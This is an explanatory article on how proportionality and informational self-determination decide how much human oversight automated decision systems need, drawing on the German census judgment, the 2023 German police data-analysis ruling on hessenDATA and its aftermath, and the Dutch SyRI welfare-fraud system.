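# Proportionality and self-determination as principles for deciding how much oversight an AI application needs

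## What the two principles ask

Proportionality and self-determination are two principles that courts, regulators and ethicists use to decide how closely people must supervise an AI application. Proportionality requires every measure that intrudes on people to achieve enough to justify what it takes from them. Self-determination is a person's ability to decide about their own life, including how automated systems treat them. Both ideas are older than AI. German administrative courts developed a testable version of proportionality in the late nineteenth century to limit police discretion, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied self-determination to computer records in 1983.

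Suppose a city office that pays housing benefit has a growing backlog of claims. It wants software that reads each new claim and either releases it for payment or holds it for a caseworker to check. The office expects an efficiency gain, meaning time, money or extra detections, over the old way of working, in which caseworkers read every claim in order of arrival. To supervise the software, the office might need only a log file that nobody opens until something goes wrong, or it might need a caseworker to confirm every hold. Perhaps it should not use such software at all. "Oversight" covers all of these options. The choice does not depend on the technology alone, because the same program needs little supervision if a hold takes up an afternoon of the claimant's time and a great deal if it costs them two months' rent.

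### The four steps of the proportionality test

The proportionality test begins with an interference, an act that restricts a fundamental right and so needs justification. Software that processes claimants' personal data interferes with their privacy even if it releases their money at once, and the interference is more serious for those whose money it holds back. A claimant who goes to court only has to show that there is an interference. The office, or the legislature that authorised the interference, then has to show that the measure has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and balanced.

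To meet the requirement of a legitimate aim, the office must name a purpose that the law allows it to pursue, such as paying correct claims sooner or catching incorrect ones. Wearing people down until they stop claiming what they are legally entitled to is not a legitimate aim. Few public measures fail this step, but no safeguard can fix a system whose purpose is unlawful. A vague aim is a more common problem, because the later steps all assess the software against its aim, and almost anything contributes to an aim like "modernising the service".

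Suitability means that the measure contributes to its aim. The office has to show that the claims the software holds contain more errors than randomly chosen claims would, and the vendor's figures from another city may not apply to its own claimants. The software need not be very accurate. But if it does no better than chance, it intrudes on people without any benefit, and the office must fix it or stop using it, even if a caseworker reviews the claims it holds.

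Under necessity, the office has to show that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. It could hold only claims with missing documents, check a random sample, run the same software on fewer data fields, or hire more caseworkers. If one of these works as well, the office must use it instead. Much of the argument is about what "equally" means, because an alternative can be less intrusive but more expensive, as caseworkers are compared with profiling software. If every saving counts as part of the aim, nearly all automation is necessary, since it is usually cheaper, but if savings never count, hardly any automation is necessary. German courts take a middle position. The state may reject an alternative that would impose much higher costs on the public, but convenience alone does not make a method necessary.

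Balancing, which lawyers also call proportionality in the strict sense, means deciding whether the harm to rights outweighs the benefit. The office sets out what it gains, and this is weighed against how many claimants wait, how long they wait, how many of them had filed a correct claim, and whether they can cover the rent meanwhile. The two sides have no common unit (Dutch welfare fraud detection offers an example of weighing by numbers). A system that fails at this step can often return in a changed form. If the office pays held claims provisionally, or releases any claim that no caseworker has opened within five days, the harm shrinks and the same software may pass. Many safeguards enter the law at this step, as conditions for allowing a measure that would otherwise do too much harm.

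The legal bases for proportionality differ in wording more than in substance. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not state the principle explicitly, but the Constitutional Court applies it to every statute that limits a fundamental right. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and allows a public authority to interfere only in accordance with the law and where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, such as the country's economic well-being. In EU law, the basis is Article 52 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Article 52*, from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists the conditions for limiting a right. The limitation must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and either genuinely meet an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others. EU judges often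 combine the necessity and balancing steps, so they may find that a measure fails without saying at which step.

### Control over one's data: the census judgment

The benefits office affects two kinds of control that make up claimants' self-determination, and a person can lose one and keep the other. Collecting claimants' data affects their control over information about themselves, and later acting on the software's output affects their control over decisions about themselves.

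The founding text for control over data is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), usually known as the census judgment. The Census Act required residents, under threat of a fine, to answer questions about their religion, work, income source, journey to work, home and rent. It also let municipalities use some of the answers to check and correct their civil registers. Many people complained to the court, and the census stopped while the case was pending.

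The judges started from two articles of the Basic Law, on human dignity and on the free development of one's personality. Earlier cases had already derived from these a right to decide how much of one's personal life to disclose. But computers could now store details indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with data from other sources into a near-complete profile, while the person concerned could check neither its accuracy nor its use. The decisive argument was that people who cannot tell who knows what about them will change how they behave. Someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a demonstration, for example, may stay at home. This harms both the person and democracy, which relies on citizens taking part. The court therefore concluded that the free development of personality requires protection against unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of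 personal data. It called the resulting right "informational self-determination", meaning the right to decide in principle who uses one's personal data and for what.

The words "in principle" matter because the court limited the right in the same judgment. People develop their personality among others and depend on communicating with them, and information about a person also reflects social reality, so it does not belong to that person alone. Individuals must therefore accept restrictions that serve an overriding public interest. The state must base these restrictions on a clear statute, keep them proportionate, and add organisational and procedural safeguards. The judges also refused to sort data into harmless and sensitive kinds, because the significance of a piece of information depends on how an authority can use and link it. They held that under automatic processing no data is insignificant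 any longer. For example, a claimant's postcode is trivial on an envelope but matters more as an input to a risk score.

Most of the census passed the test. The judges considered alternatives to decide whether it was necessary. They found that voluntary sample surveys still carried too many sources of error, and that linking existing administrative registers would have been no less intrusive, since it required a means of combining data about particular people across registers. For the time being, they accepted the legislature's assessment of the statistical methods, which suggests that the burden of proof is lighter in practice than it sounds, at least where experts disagree about forecasts. They also attached a duty to review the question as methods improved. By 2011, Germany's census drew largely on registers and a sample survey, and the rules for it were compatible with informational self-determination,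 according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Provisions regarding the 2011 Census are constitutional* (2018).

In 1983, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down three of the census act's provisions on passing data on. It voided the comparison with civil registers because it mixed statistics with everyday administration, which made it unsuitable for its purpose and left citizens unable to see where their answers would end up. The act forbade officials to use the information against the person who had given it, but the judges found this protection insufficient. They also voided two rules on transfers to other authorities because they lacked a clear purpose, but kept one on transfers for research. For the rest of the census, they ordered additional safeguards: written notice of people's rights, early deletion of names and addresses, and a ban on census takers working close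 to their own homes. The data protection blogger poklaszlo recounts in *The birth of informational self-determination* (2023) that the census finally went ahead in 1987. In *German Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), judgment of 15 December 1983*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing traces the purpose limitation rule in today's EU data protection law to the judges' refusal to let the state stockpile personal data.

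### Control over decisions about oneself

A benefits office could handle its data impeccably and still leave claimants with no influence over what happens to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Ernst (2020) describes how automated systems use tailored decisions and suggestions to influence matters long left to individual self-determination, and how hard it becomes for people to notice or avoid this influence. A claimant whose payment is late because a system sorted her claim may blame a slow office, and she cannot contest the sorting if she does not know it took place.

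Two policy documents applied both principles to the governance of AI. An expert group set up by the European Commission presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after a consultation on the draft drew more than 500 comments. The group wanted people who interact with AI to keep full self-determination over themselves, and practitioners to keep means in proportion to ends. Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements. The guidelines are not binding, although the EU's later AI Act refers to them.

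UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's General Conference adopted in November 2021, is also voluntary. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. It comes closer to the legal test because it says that anyone who wants to use AI should justify both using it at all and the method they choose. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and rest on rigorous science. A human should make the final decision when it would be hard to reverse. The Recommendation also rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, whatever the benefit.

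Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together* that the specialised literature often ties human oversight to autonomy, understood as a right of self-determination, whereas under Article 14 of the AI Act its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A caseworker who silently corrects the software's mistakes reduces risk but gives the claimant no more say than before. To serve self-determination, oversight has to give the claimant a say in the decision.

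### Consent and the alternatives to it

Consent is the most familiar way to give people a say, but it works poorly for a benefits office because someone who needs help with the rent will agree to any terms. Face recognition in schools, workplaces and shops raises the same difficulty. The census judgment relied almost entirely on other safeguards. Answering the census was compulsory, but the judges held that the state could still respect informational self-determination if it told people their rights, used the data only for the purpose it was collected for, deleted identifying details and let independent data protection officers supervise the work.

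Other arrangements can give people a say in how the office decides. A claimant might object and ask for a caseworker instead of the software. She might get an explanation, which she needs to point out that the software has read her old address. Human review goes further, because a person checks an individual output and can change it. The right to such review has come before the courts in cases about credit scoring. UNESCO recommends both explanation and review, so that people can get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a named member of staff who has the power to correct it.

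All of these work one claimant at a time, so they can miss faults that show up only across many claims. Nobody can tell from a single letter that the software holds every second claim from one housing estate. Tenants' groups, equality bodies or a panel of claimants could spot this if the office showed them the totals before and after launch. This is one reason it makes sense that the UNESCO text includes public oversight in human oversight and calls for marginalised groups to participate throughout a system's life.

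### What oversight can consist of

Ranged roughly from light to heavy, the office's options look like this:

- It keeps a log of every hold, with the data behind it, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.
- It tells claimants that software sorts their claims, and explains a hold on request.
- It limits which data the software may read and sets a deletion period.
- It lets claimants object, or gives every held claim to a caseworker for human review.
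- It writes an impact assessment before launch, setting out what the software may do to people and how the office will limit this, and it pays for regular audits.
- A regulator or a court supervises the office from outside.
- The law sets a threshold, a fact that must exist before the software may run on someone at all, such as a contradiction between two documents.
- The law prohibits the use.

The expert group's guidelines use three terms for people's roles in overseeing a system. With a human in the loop, someone can intervene in every decision cycle, as when a caseworker confirms each hold before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the software runs by itself while a supervisor who helped design it monitors the figures and steps in when they look wrong. A human in command considers the whole activity, including its social effects, and decides whether, when and how to use the system.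 In the benefits example, that would be the head of the office or the city council.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the three modes to levels of risk. They put a human on the loop for low-risk work, such as software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in drug trials and passes on the ones it cannot handle. They put a human in the loop where the risk is medium or high, as when software picks candidates for a trial. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the software's warnings about patient safety. Under the expert group's definitions, that looks more like a human in the loop. Matching modes to risk is useful as long as nobody treats the modes as substitutes for one another, because an office where a caseworker reviews every file still needs someone with the authority to switch the software off.

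It is unclear how much protection the caseworker provides. Corrêa and colleagues note the standard objections that reviewers rely too much on the system, lack the time to judge for themselves, or do not know enough to challenge it. They still regard human oversight as a worthwhile safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. The researcher Ben Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, is more critical. He argues that people cannot do what oversight policies expect of them and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, so institutions should bear more of the responsibility than individual reviewers. Another worry is that a reviewer with no real power simply becomes the person to blame. Human review can still be useful to the benefits office, but before counting it as a safeguard, the office should find out how often its caseworkers overturn a hold and whether they are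 right when they do.

### Proportionality in two directions

Besides protecting claimants from the office, proportionality limits what oversight may require of the provider, which develops the software, and the deployer, which uses it on people. This limit has a direct basis in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, under which EU measures may not go beyond what the treaties' objectives require. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue on practical grounds that the amount of review should match the risk and impact of the decision, because expert review takes time and delay can itself do harm in an emergency.

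Suppose, for illustration, that the office receives 10,000 claims a month and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every claim then takes about 830 hours, or roughly six full-time staff. If caseworkers instead check only the 800 claims the software holds, and spend twenty minutes on each, the work takes about 270 hours and the people whose rent is at stake get a more careful reading. Requiring a human check on every released payment as well would burden the office heavily and delay payments to the claimants the rule was meant to protect.

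The census judgment is an early example of the same reasoning. The Federal Constitutional Court normally requires the state to specify in advance what it will use personal data for. It dropped this requirement for statistics because planners cannot know beforehand every question they will need the data to answer, and a strict rule would have defeated the purpose of collecting it. Instead, the court required safeguards better suited to statistics, chiefly confidentiality and early anonymisation, which were meant to keep the level of protection from falling.

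The two directions are not symmetrical, however, because a claimant's privacy is a fundamental right and a city office's convenience is not. The office's costs count mainly because taxpayers and other claimants bear them. The efficiency gain can also be counted twice, once to justify the intrusion and again to argue that safeguards would be too expensive. If an office promised savings on the assumption that nobody would review the holds, and then finds that reviewers would use up the savings, its case for the software was weaker than it thought, but this does not by itself justify doing without the reviewers.

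## Police data analysis in Germany

The police can make a stronger case for efficiency than a benefits office can, because the only warning of a murder may be in a file that nobody has connected to another. Several of Germany's states, which run most of the country's policing, use software that looks for such connections. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled on the laws authorising its use in Hesse and Hamburg. The judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), permits the software under conditions that depend on how much it is allowed to do. Since then, German legislatures have been trying to meet those conditions or get around them.

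### hessenDATA

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the US company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. A year later the state parliament gave it its own legal basis, § 25a of the state's police act. Hamburg adopted nearly the same wording in 2019, but its police had not yet used the power when the court ruled.

Hesse justified the platform by arguing that officers missed signs of coming crimes because police records were kept in separate systems, each with its own users and permitted purposes. According to the explanatory notes to the law, problems with the flow of information had become especially clear during the murders that the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, committed across Germany.

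hessenDATA drew automatically on three databases. POLAS held law enforcement records, and CRIME-ST held data that the police kept for future investigations. ComVor, the case management system, covered everyday police work: complaints, investigation reports and notes on traffic accidents, with the names of those who had complained, witnessed something or been in the accident. The platform also took in telephone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. Officers could request records from other states and, with a court order, material from social networks. The platform had no direct connection to the internet and used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

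At the hearing in December 2022, the state's interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the platform, most of them criminal investigators, and that they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these, the police were averting a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary: officers were looking for signs of serious crimes that someone might commit later. The court reviewed only the precautionary power, because the complainants had not shown in enough detail how the rest of the law might violate their rights. Its ruling therefore covered about six-sevenths of the platform's use and left the power to avert dangers in place.

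### Why the analysis is an interference of its own

The police already lawfully held the data used in hessenDATA, but German law restricts the reuse of such data through a rule called purpose limitation. An authority may follow up leads in its own data as long as it pursues the same task and protects the same interests as when it collected the data. If the police want to use data from an intrusive measure for a new purpose, the court asks whether they could lawfully collect it again for that purpose by equally intrusive means.

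The judges thought this rule might not be enough for automated analysis. It dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, which limited how much officers could find out. Software removes that limit. It can combine a witness statement, a number plate and a phone record into a profile of someone's movements or relationships, and it can produce a suspicion that none of the files contained. The court therefore treated the analysis as an interference with the informational self-determination of everyone whose data it processes, separate from the original collection and requiring its own justification. This reasoning builds on the view in the 1983 census judgment that the significance of data depends on how an authority can link it.

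Removing the limit also benefits the police, and the court accepted this as a legitimate aim. It followed Hesse's account that officers face larger and more varied streams of data, above all in terrorism and organised crime, and cannot search them by conventional means in the time they have. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the court's press release, covers suitability and necessity in a sentence each. The analysis can reveal signs of serious crime in police records that would otherwise go unnoticed, and no less intrusive method does this equally well. The judges did not make these findings depend on a count of prevented crimes. That is generous to the police, and it left the whole case to be decided at the balancing step, where the gain in efficiency counts both for and against the analysis. The slowness of police work had protected people, although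 nobody designed it to, so a faster method has to come with rules that replace this protection.

### The sliding scale

The court did not set a single standard because one law may allow little more than a name search while another lets software rate people. The severity of the intrusion depends on what the statute permits, and a legislature can reduce it through the choices in this table.

| Feature | More severe | Less severe |
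|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Unlimited records, automatic feeds, a link to the internet | The force's own records, which an officer adds by hand for each analysis |
| Kind of data | Biometric data, or data from intelligence services and intrusive surveillance | No such data |
| People in the data | Victims, witnesses and other bystanders | Suspects in weighty cases and their close contacts |
| Storage | Large stocks of phone data with no time limit | Maximum storage periods |
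| Search | An open search for statistical oddities | Search terms from the facts of a case, with few automatic steps |
| Result | A machine rating of how dangerous a person is | Plain matches, or dangerous places instead of people |
| Software | Self-learning, or too complex to scrutinise | Simple matching that people can follow |
| Errors | A high error rate or a likely discriminatory effect | Good data and ways to find and correct mistakes |
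| Access | Many users with broad purposes | A few qualified officers with defined purposes |
| Consequences | Police action against people who gave no cause for it | Strict conditions on using the results |

The court also found mass matching less intrusive for people who do not match if the search runs through the records of thousands of uninvolved people in seconds and the police do nothing further about those without a match. The chance that a bystander turns up as a match and officers start investigating weighs heavily.

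From the severity follows what the police need before they may run an analysis:

| Severity | Justification |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example because the software can build detailed profiles | An identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious, because the statute narrows data and methods | An identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold |
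| Slight, because the police learn no more than they could by slower manual work, or only locate dangerous places | Purpose limitation alone |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts that show what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and point to particular people, at least clearly enough for the police to direct the measure mainly at them. The police need not know how events will unfold. The facts probably suffice if a man has announced an attack on a Christmas market and started buying chemicals, but general experience that burglars tend to strike again is not enough. Even at the lowest level, the police need some grounds for analyzing personal data, because the court ruled out any precautionary analysis without them.

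If a legislature wants to let the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, it must write the limits into the statute. The statute must specify which datasets the platform may take in, restrict the degree of automation, expressly exclude self-learning systems, and bar data from bugged homes and hacked devices. The police authorities may settle technical details only if the statute requires them to document and publish their decisions. Restrictions that exist only in the software's settings do not reduce the severity of the interference with people's rights, because the police could change those settings at any time.

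### Two imagined tools

Suppose an officer types in the name of a man just arrested for stealing cars. The program searches the force's own records of earlier suspects and lists the files that contain the name. A clerk could produce the same list in an afternoon, so purpose limitation alone should be enough of a safeguard.

The assessment changes if the program also searches the case management system and then repeats the search for everyone who shares an address or a phone number with the man. The search now includes witnesses and neighbours, and the program maps a network that no clerk would have had time to draw, though the officer sees the same search box. Under the scale, the police would need either an identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest. If the program could add links without limit, they would need both, and car theft would no longer be sufficient grounds.

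Nearly every entry in the "more severe" column would apply to a program that learns from old files which people later became violent and rescores everyone in the case management system each night. Such a program would cover bystanders, search without a suspicion, and rate individuals, and its users could not easily reconstruct a score. The police would need an identifiable danger to life or a comparable interest before they ran it. They could hardly ever meet this condition, because a nightly run is meant to find people about whom they know nothing yet. At most they could score the ten members of a group after facts had pointed to an attack by that group, and even then the court would demand special procedural safeguards because the software is self-learning. The judgment does not ban risk scores in general, but it permits very little of what a police force would want to use them for.

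### Where the two laws fell short

The laws of Hesse and Hamburg belonged at the top of the scale because they put almost no limits on the data or methods police could use. They allowed an analysis in "justified individual cases" if it was necessary to prevent an offence from a long list in the Code of Criminal Procedure. The court accepted that this condition excluded purely speculative searches, but found that it required far less than an identifiable danger, partly because the list includes preparatory acts, which are punishable before they endanger anyone.

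The hearing gave an idea of how many bystanders the data covered. Germany's federal data protection commissioner said that a single radio cell query, in which the police obtain the records of phones that used a particular mast, yields around 100,000 pieces of data. Hesse's own commissioner said that two years of such queries were accessible. The interior ministry replied that precautionary analyses did not use them, but the statute did not clearly rule this out, and nobody was labelling data by its origin. The ministry also argued that everyone in the case management system was "involved" in the police sense simply because the police had documented something about them, which would mean that nobody in the system counted as a bystander.

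Hesse's best defence was that its police did much less than the law allowed. According to the ministry, officers ran a precautionary analysis only if they had at least a factual suspicion that someone had already committed a listed offence and expected similar offences to follow. Both states added that the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist. The judges accepted neither point, because the severity of an interference with rights depends on what the statute permits, including what future software will make possible.

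The police in Hesse had restrained themselves, but the ministry's own evidence showed why unwritten restraint is unreliable. For certain fields of crime, the police assumed in every case that more offences were imminent. They also routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable without checking it for the case at hand. Outsiders could not see either habit because Hesse had not published its practice.

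The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. It let Hesse's continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest because the police there depended on it, but set conditions that made much of the described practice binding. Officers needed facts that supported the suspicion of a particularly serious offence, and they had to expect similar offences that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to confirm in writing that these conditions were met and that the data they used was suited to preventing the crime. They could not use data from phone tapping, undercover officers or similarly serious intrusions.

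### Oversight at every level

Unlike a benefits claimant, who at least notices that her money is late, someone whose name hessenDATA has processed usually never finds out, and so cannot object, ask for an explanation or go to court. This leaves almost no room for self-determination. It also means, as the judges pointed out, that courts can rarely narrow a vague police power case by case.

The court therefore required transparency, legal protection and oversight for every such law, wherever it falls on the scale. Police officers must explain in writing, in each case, why they are analysing particular datasets to prevent particular offences. Data protection officers within the police and independent ones outside can divide the checks in a graduated system, and they may check at random. Where the police themselves set the criteria for an analysis, they must publish them so that reviewers can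 check the analysis against them. Complex software also needs safeguards against its higher error rates, possibly including state monitoring of its performance over time.

These duties seem manageable. If each written reason took ten minutes, 14,000 uses would take Hesse's police about 2,300 hours a year, or little more than an hour for each person with access. An independent officer who sampled one case in a hundred would have 140 files to read. It is less clear how much such checks achieve. The officer could judge from a file whether the reasons are plausible, but someone would also have to test the software's links to see whether it had connected the right people. The court left such details open because the complaints about them were inadmissible.

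### Self-learning software and air passengers

When discussing self-learning systems, the judges cited the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 21 June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*. That case concerned an EU directive under which airlines pass their passengers' booking data to national authorities, which compare it with databases and with criteria for suspicious travel. Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the EU court concluded that it rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.

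Their reasons concern human review, because under the directive a person has to check each match before the authorities act on it. If nobody can tell why the program picked out a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to examine and the passenger has little to contest in court. The German court cited the ruling when it raised the same worry, that the results of machine learning may become so hard to scrutinise that the state loses control over the technology. It was also concerned that software may develop discriminatory patterns, and that relying on a private or foreign supplier may allow third parties to manipulate or read the data unnoticed.

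Both courts exclude self-learning systems from screening without prior suspicion. The EU ruling does so for a scheme that screens everyone who boards a plane, and the German court requires the statute to rule out these systems for analysis before an identifiable danger exists. The EU ruling may seem stricter because the German court allows self-learning systems in other police work if special safeguards make up for the loss of scrutiny. But this difference mainly concerns cases where the police have already identified a danger and a person, which the EU judges did not have to decide.

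### The laws since 2023

Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, reports that Hesse and Hamburg revised their rules after the judgment, while other states and the federal government began creating their own powers. Bäuerle places the ruling among nearly three dozen decisions on the information powers of security authorities in which the court did not reject the instrument itself but required changes to make it proportionate. An expert opinion for the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, criticises legislatures for leaving the court to develop security law and then copying its limits into their statutes.

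Baden-Württemberg's law shows what such copying can achieve. The Gesetzblatt für Baden-Württemberg (2025), the state's law gazette, published it on 2 December 2025 as § 47a of the police act. According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetzesbeschluss des Landtags*, an officer has to start each analysis by hand and use targeted search criteria that follow from specific facts. On some of the permitted grounds, the search must focus on people the police act holds responsible for a danger. The platform may not connect directly to internet services, the police have to prevent discriminatory algorithms, and officers make the final assessment and decide what to do next. Most of these rules match entries in the "less severe" column. The rule on final assessment is weaker than it sounds because it applies only after the software has drawn its connections.

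Plans in other states have met more resistance. In an expert opinion on the draft § 45a of Lower Saxony's police act, Pfeffer (2026) called the power extremely intrusive and reminded the legislature that it must satisfy EU law as well as the 2023 judgment. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) classes the analysis tools as generally high-risk under the AI Act and considers many of the constitutional limits unresolved. *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, a topic page of the news site netzpolitik.org, reports that experts rejected Saxony-Anhalt's bill before the state parliament voted on it, and that young lawyers in Thuringia are campaigning against similar plans.

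The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that brings test cases, supports complaints against two of the new laws before the Federal Constitutional Court. In Bavaria, where the police use Palantir's software under the name VeRA, GFF (2025) challenges Article 61a of the state's police act, partly because it considers the provision unclear and objects to its references to other statutes. In Hesse, GFF argues that the legislature's revision of § 25a has not made the interference any less severe.

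The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers that the court had heard in 2022, supported the challenge to Hesse's law on technical grounds. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, object that the law does not specify the methods of analysis and so leaves open how intrusive they can be. They also discuss whether the software can be audited, the inclusion of outside data and the training of AI. If they are right about the methods, Hesse has repeated the main fault of its 2018 law, and only a stricter threshold could save the current one.

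### The federal drafts of 2026

The federal government wants the same kind of power for its own police. An earlier coalition tried in 2024, after several terrorist attacks, but failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. In March 2026 the interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) drafted the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), which would add a new § 9b on automated data analysis to the law governing the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). The package also covers the Federal Police and includes powers to search the internet for faces.

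A separate government bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would add § 98e, on data analysis across cases, to the Code of Criminal Procedure. This would extend the technique from preventing crimes to prosecuting them. ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) credits the software with helping to solve murders and child abuse. But the court noted in 2023 that Hesse's police could not use § 25a to prosecute past crimes, because it authorises only prevention. Solved cases are therefore better evidence of the efficiency gain from a power like § 98e than from the precautionary searches that made up most of hessenDATA's use.

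For prosecution, the natural counterpart to an identifiable danger is a suspicion based on facts. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the bill for setting its thresholds too low and for not requiring a judge to authorise the analysis. She also warns that the software will increasingly help determine which patterns count as suspicious and which investigations follow. A judge's approval would help more with the low thresholds than with the software's influence, since a judge sees the request for authorisation but not how the program works.

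On 21 September 2026 the interior committee of the Bundestag heard eight experts on the package. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that nearly all of them, apart from the police representatives, wanted changes, and that some wanted the new powers dropped. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the federal university for public administration, told the committee that the rules on data analysis still needed groundwork. He called data analysis probably the most powerful instrument the legislature had had to decide on in 25 years.

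Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, considered the powers up to date and praised their technology-neutral wording. Her praise is understandable, since the agency does not want to wait for a new law each time its software changes, but such wording is also risky. The court measures severity by everything a statute allows, so open wording raises the assessed severity of a law. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP answered the judgment better by arguing that the draft lets authorities retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions. Whether that is enough depends on how closely the reason has to resemble an identifiable danger.

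### What the two sides disagree about

Police representatives mostly point to the harm of going without data analysis. After the 2023 judgment, Peglow, who chaired the detectives' association BDK, urged the states' interior ministers to create constitutional rules quickly. He wrote that crime was moving into the digital world every day while officers fought criminal and terrorist networks as they had 20 years earlier. In North Rhine-Westphalia, another early adopter, interior minister Herbert Reul called it "insane" to forgo modern technology for preventing crime (Schalamon, 2026, *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software*).

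Few of the critics dispute that the police need better tools. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the ways to lower severity that the court set out in detail, above all the choice of datasets. This seems to be the strongest complaint. If accident witnesses were left out of precautionary searches, the police would lose some leads, but a great many people would be kept out of the search. A legislature that considers those leads indispensable can still allow the data to be used once an identifiable danger has arisen.

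In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) argues that the federal drafts do nothing to stop officers from searching all the available data for one relevant item. The drafts also leave open how the state will prevent discrimination, keep people in control of the analysis and give those affected an effective legal remedy. The 2023 judgment treats all three as matters of proportionality but gives legislatures few details to copy.

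Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further than the court has so far. To be ready for a search, the police have to merge their records into a permanent pool, which includes victims, witnesses and bystanders before anyone runs a search. Botta regards the merging itself as a serious interference and considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither storage periods nor a threshold for what enters the pool. The judgment lists storage periods among the factors that determine severity, which supports his view, but it also treats a search as less intrusive for people who do not match, which counts against it. If the court adopts his view, a strict threshold for searches will no longer be enough, and the states will have to rebuild the underlying databases.

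Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain that police forces find a ready-made platform attractive because their own systems, which have grown over many years, are hard to connect, and the pressure to analyse data faster keeps rising. But using such a platform makes them dependent on one company and its technology. Hesse's licence is due to expire in 2027, as ntv reports, and Reul wants a European alternative. A different supplier could reduce the risk of hidden access from abroad that worried the court, but a European platform with the same data and functions would need the same threshold as Gotham.

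## Dutch welfare fraud detection

Benefit fraud rarely threatens anyone's life, so a welfare agency that wants to link its records has to justify this mainly by the money it protects. The Dutch government made that case for SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), which combined files from several public bodies to identify people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court found the law behind SyRI incompatible with the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges agreed with the government about the system's purpose and the need to fight fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

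### From linked files to a risk report

SyRI grew out of joint inspections by intervention teams, which Dutch municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax administration ran from 2003. They soon began to compare their files. In a project called Waterproof, which started in 2005, officials used water consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised this, and investigators moved the work into a closed environment known as the "black box", which they used until 2010. Parliament gave the practice a statutory basis from 1 January 2014.

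The law listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could link. They covered work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, permits and education funding, as well as whether someone had health insurance or had to take a civic integration course. The list excluded medical records. SyRI could not use data outside these categories, but the judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that did not fit one of them.

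A person's data passed through five stages:

1. Two or more public bodies asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for a project. They had to name its aim, the data each would supply and the risk model. A steering group advised the minister, who announced the start in the Government Gazette.
2. A foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau, linked the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes.
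3. The foundation ran the coded files against the risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, with more points for rarer ones, and a total that reached a preset cut-off counted as a potential hit.
4. The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to an analysis unit at the social affairs inspectorate, whose staff removed false hits and decided who was worth investigating.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each remaining person to the bodies that had asked for the project. Police and prosecutors could request it too. The report could stay in a register for up to two years.

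The government gave the court a few examples of what might raise suspicion, such as a person who received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as a married person. No authority could cut off a benefit based on a risk report alone. If the analysts decided not to issue a report, they had to destroy the person's data within four weeks.

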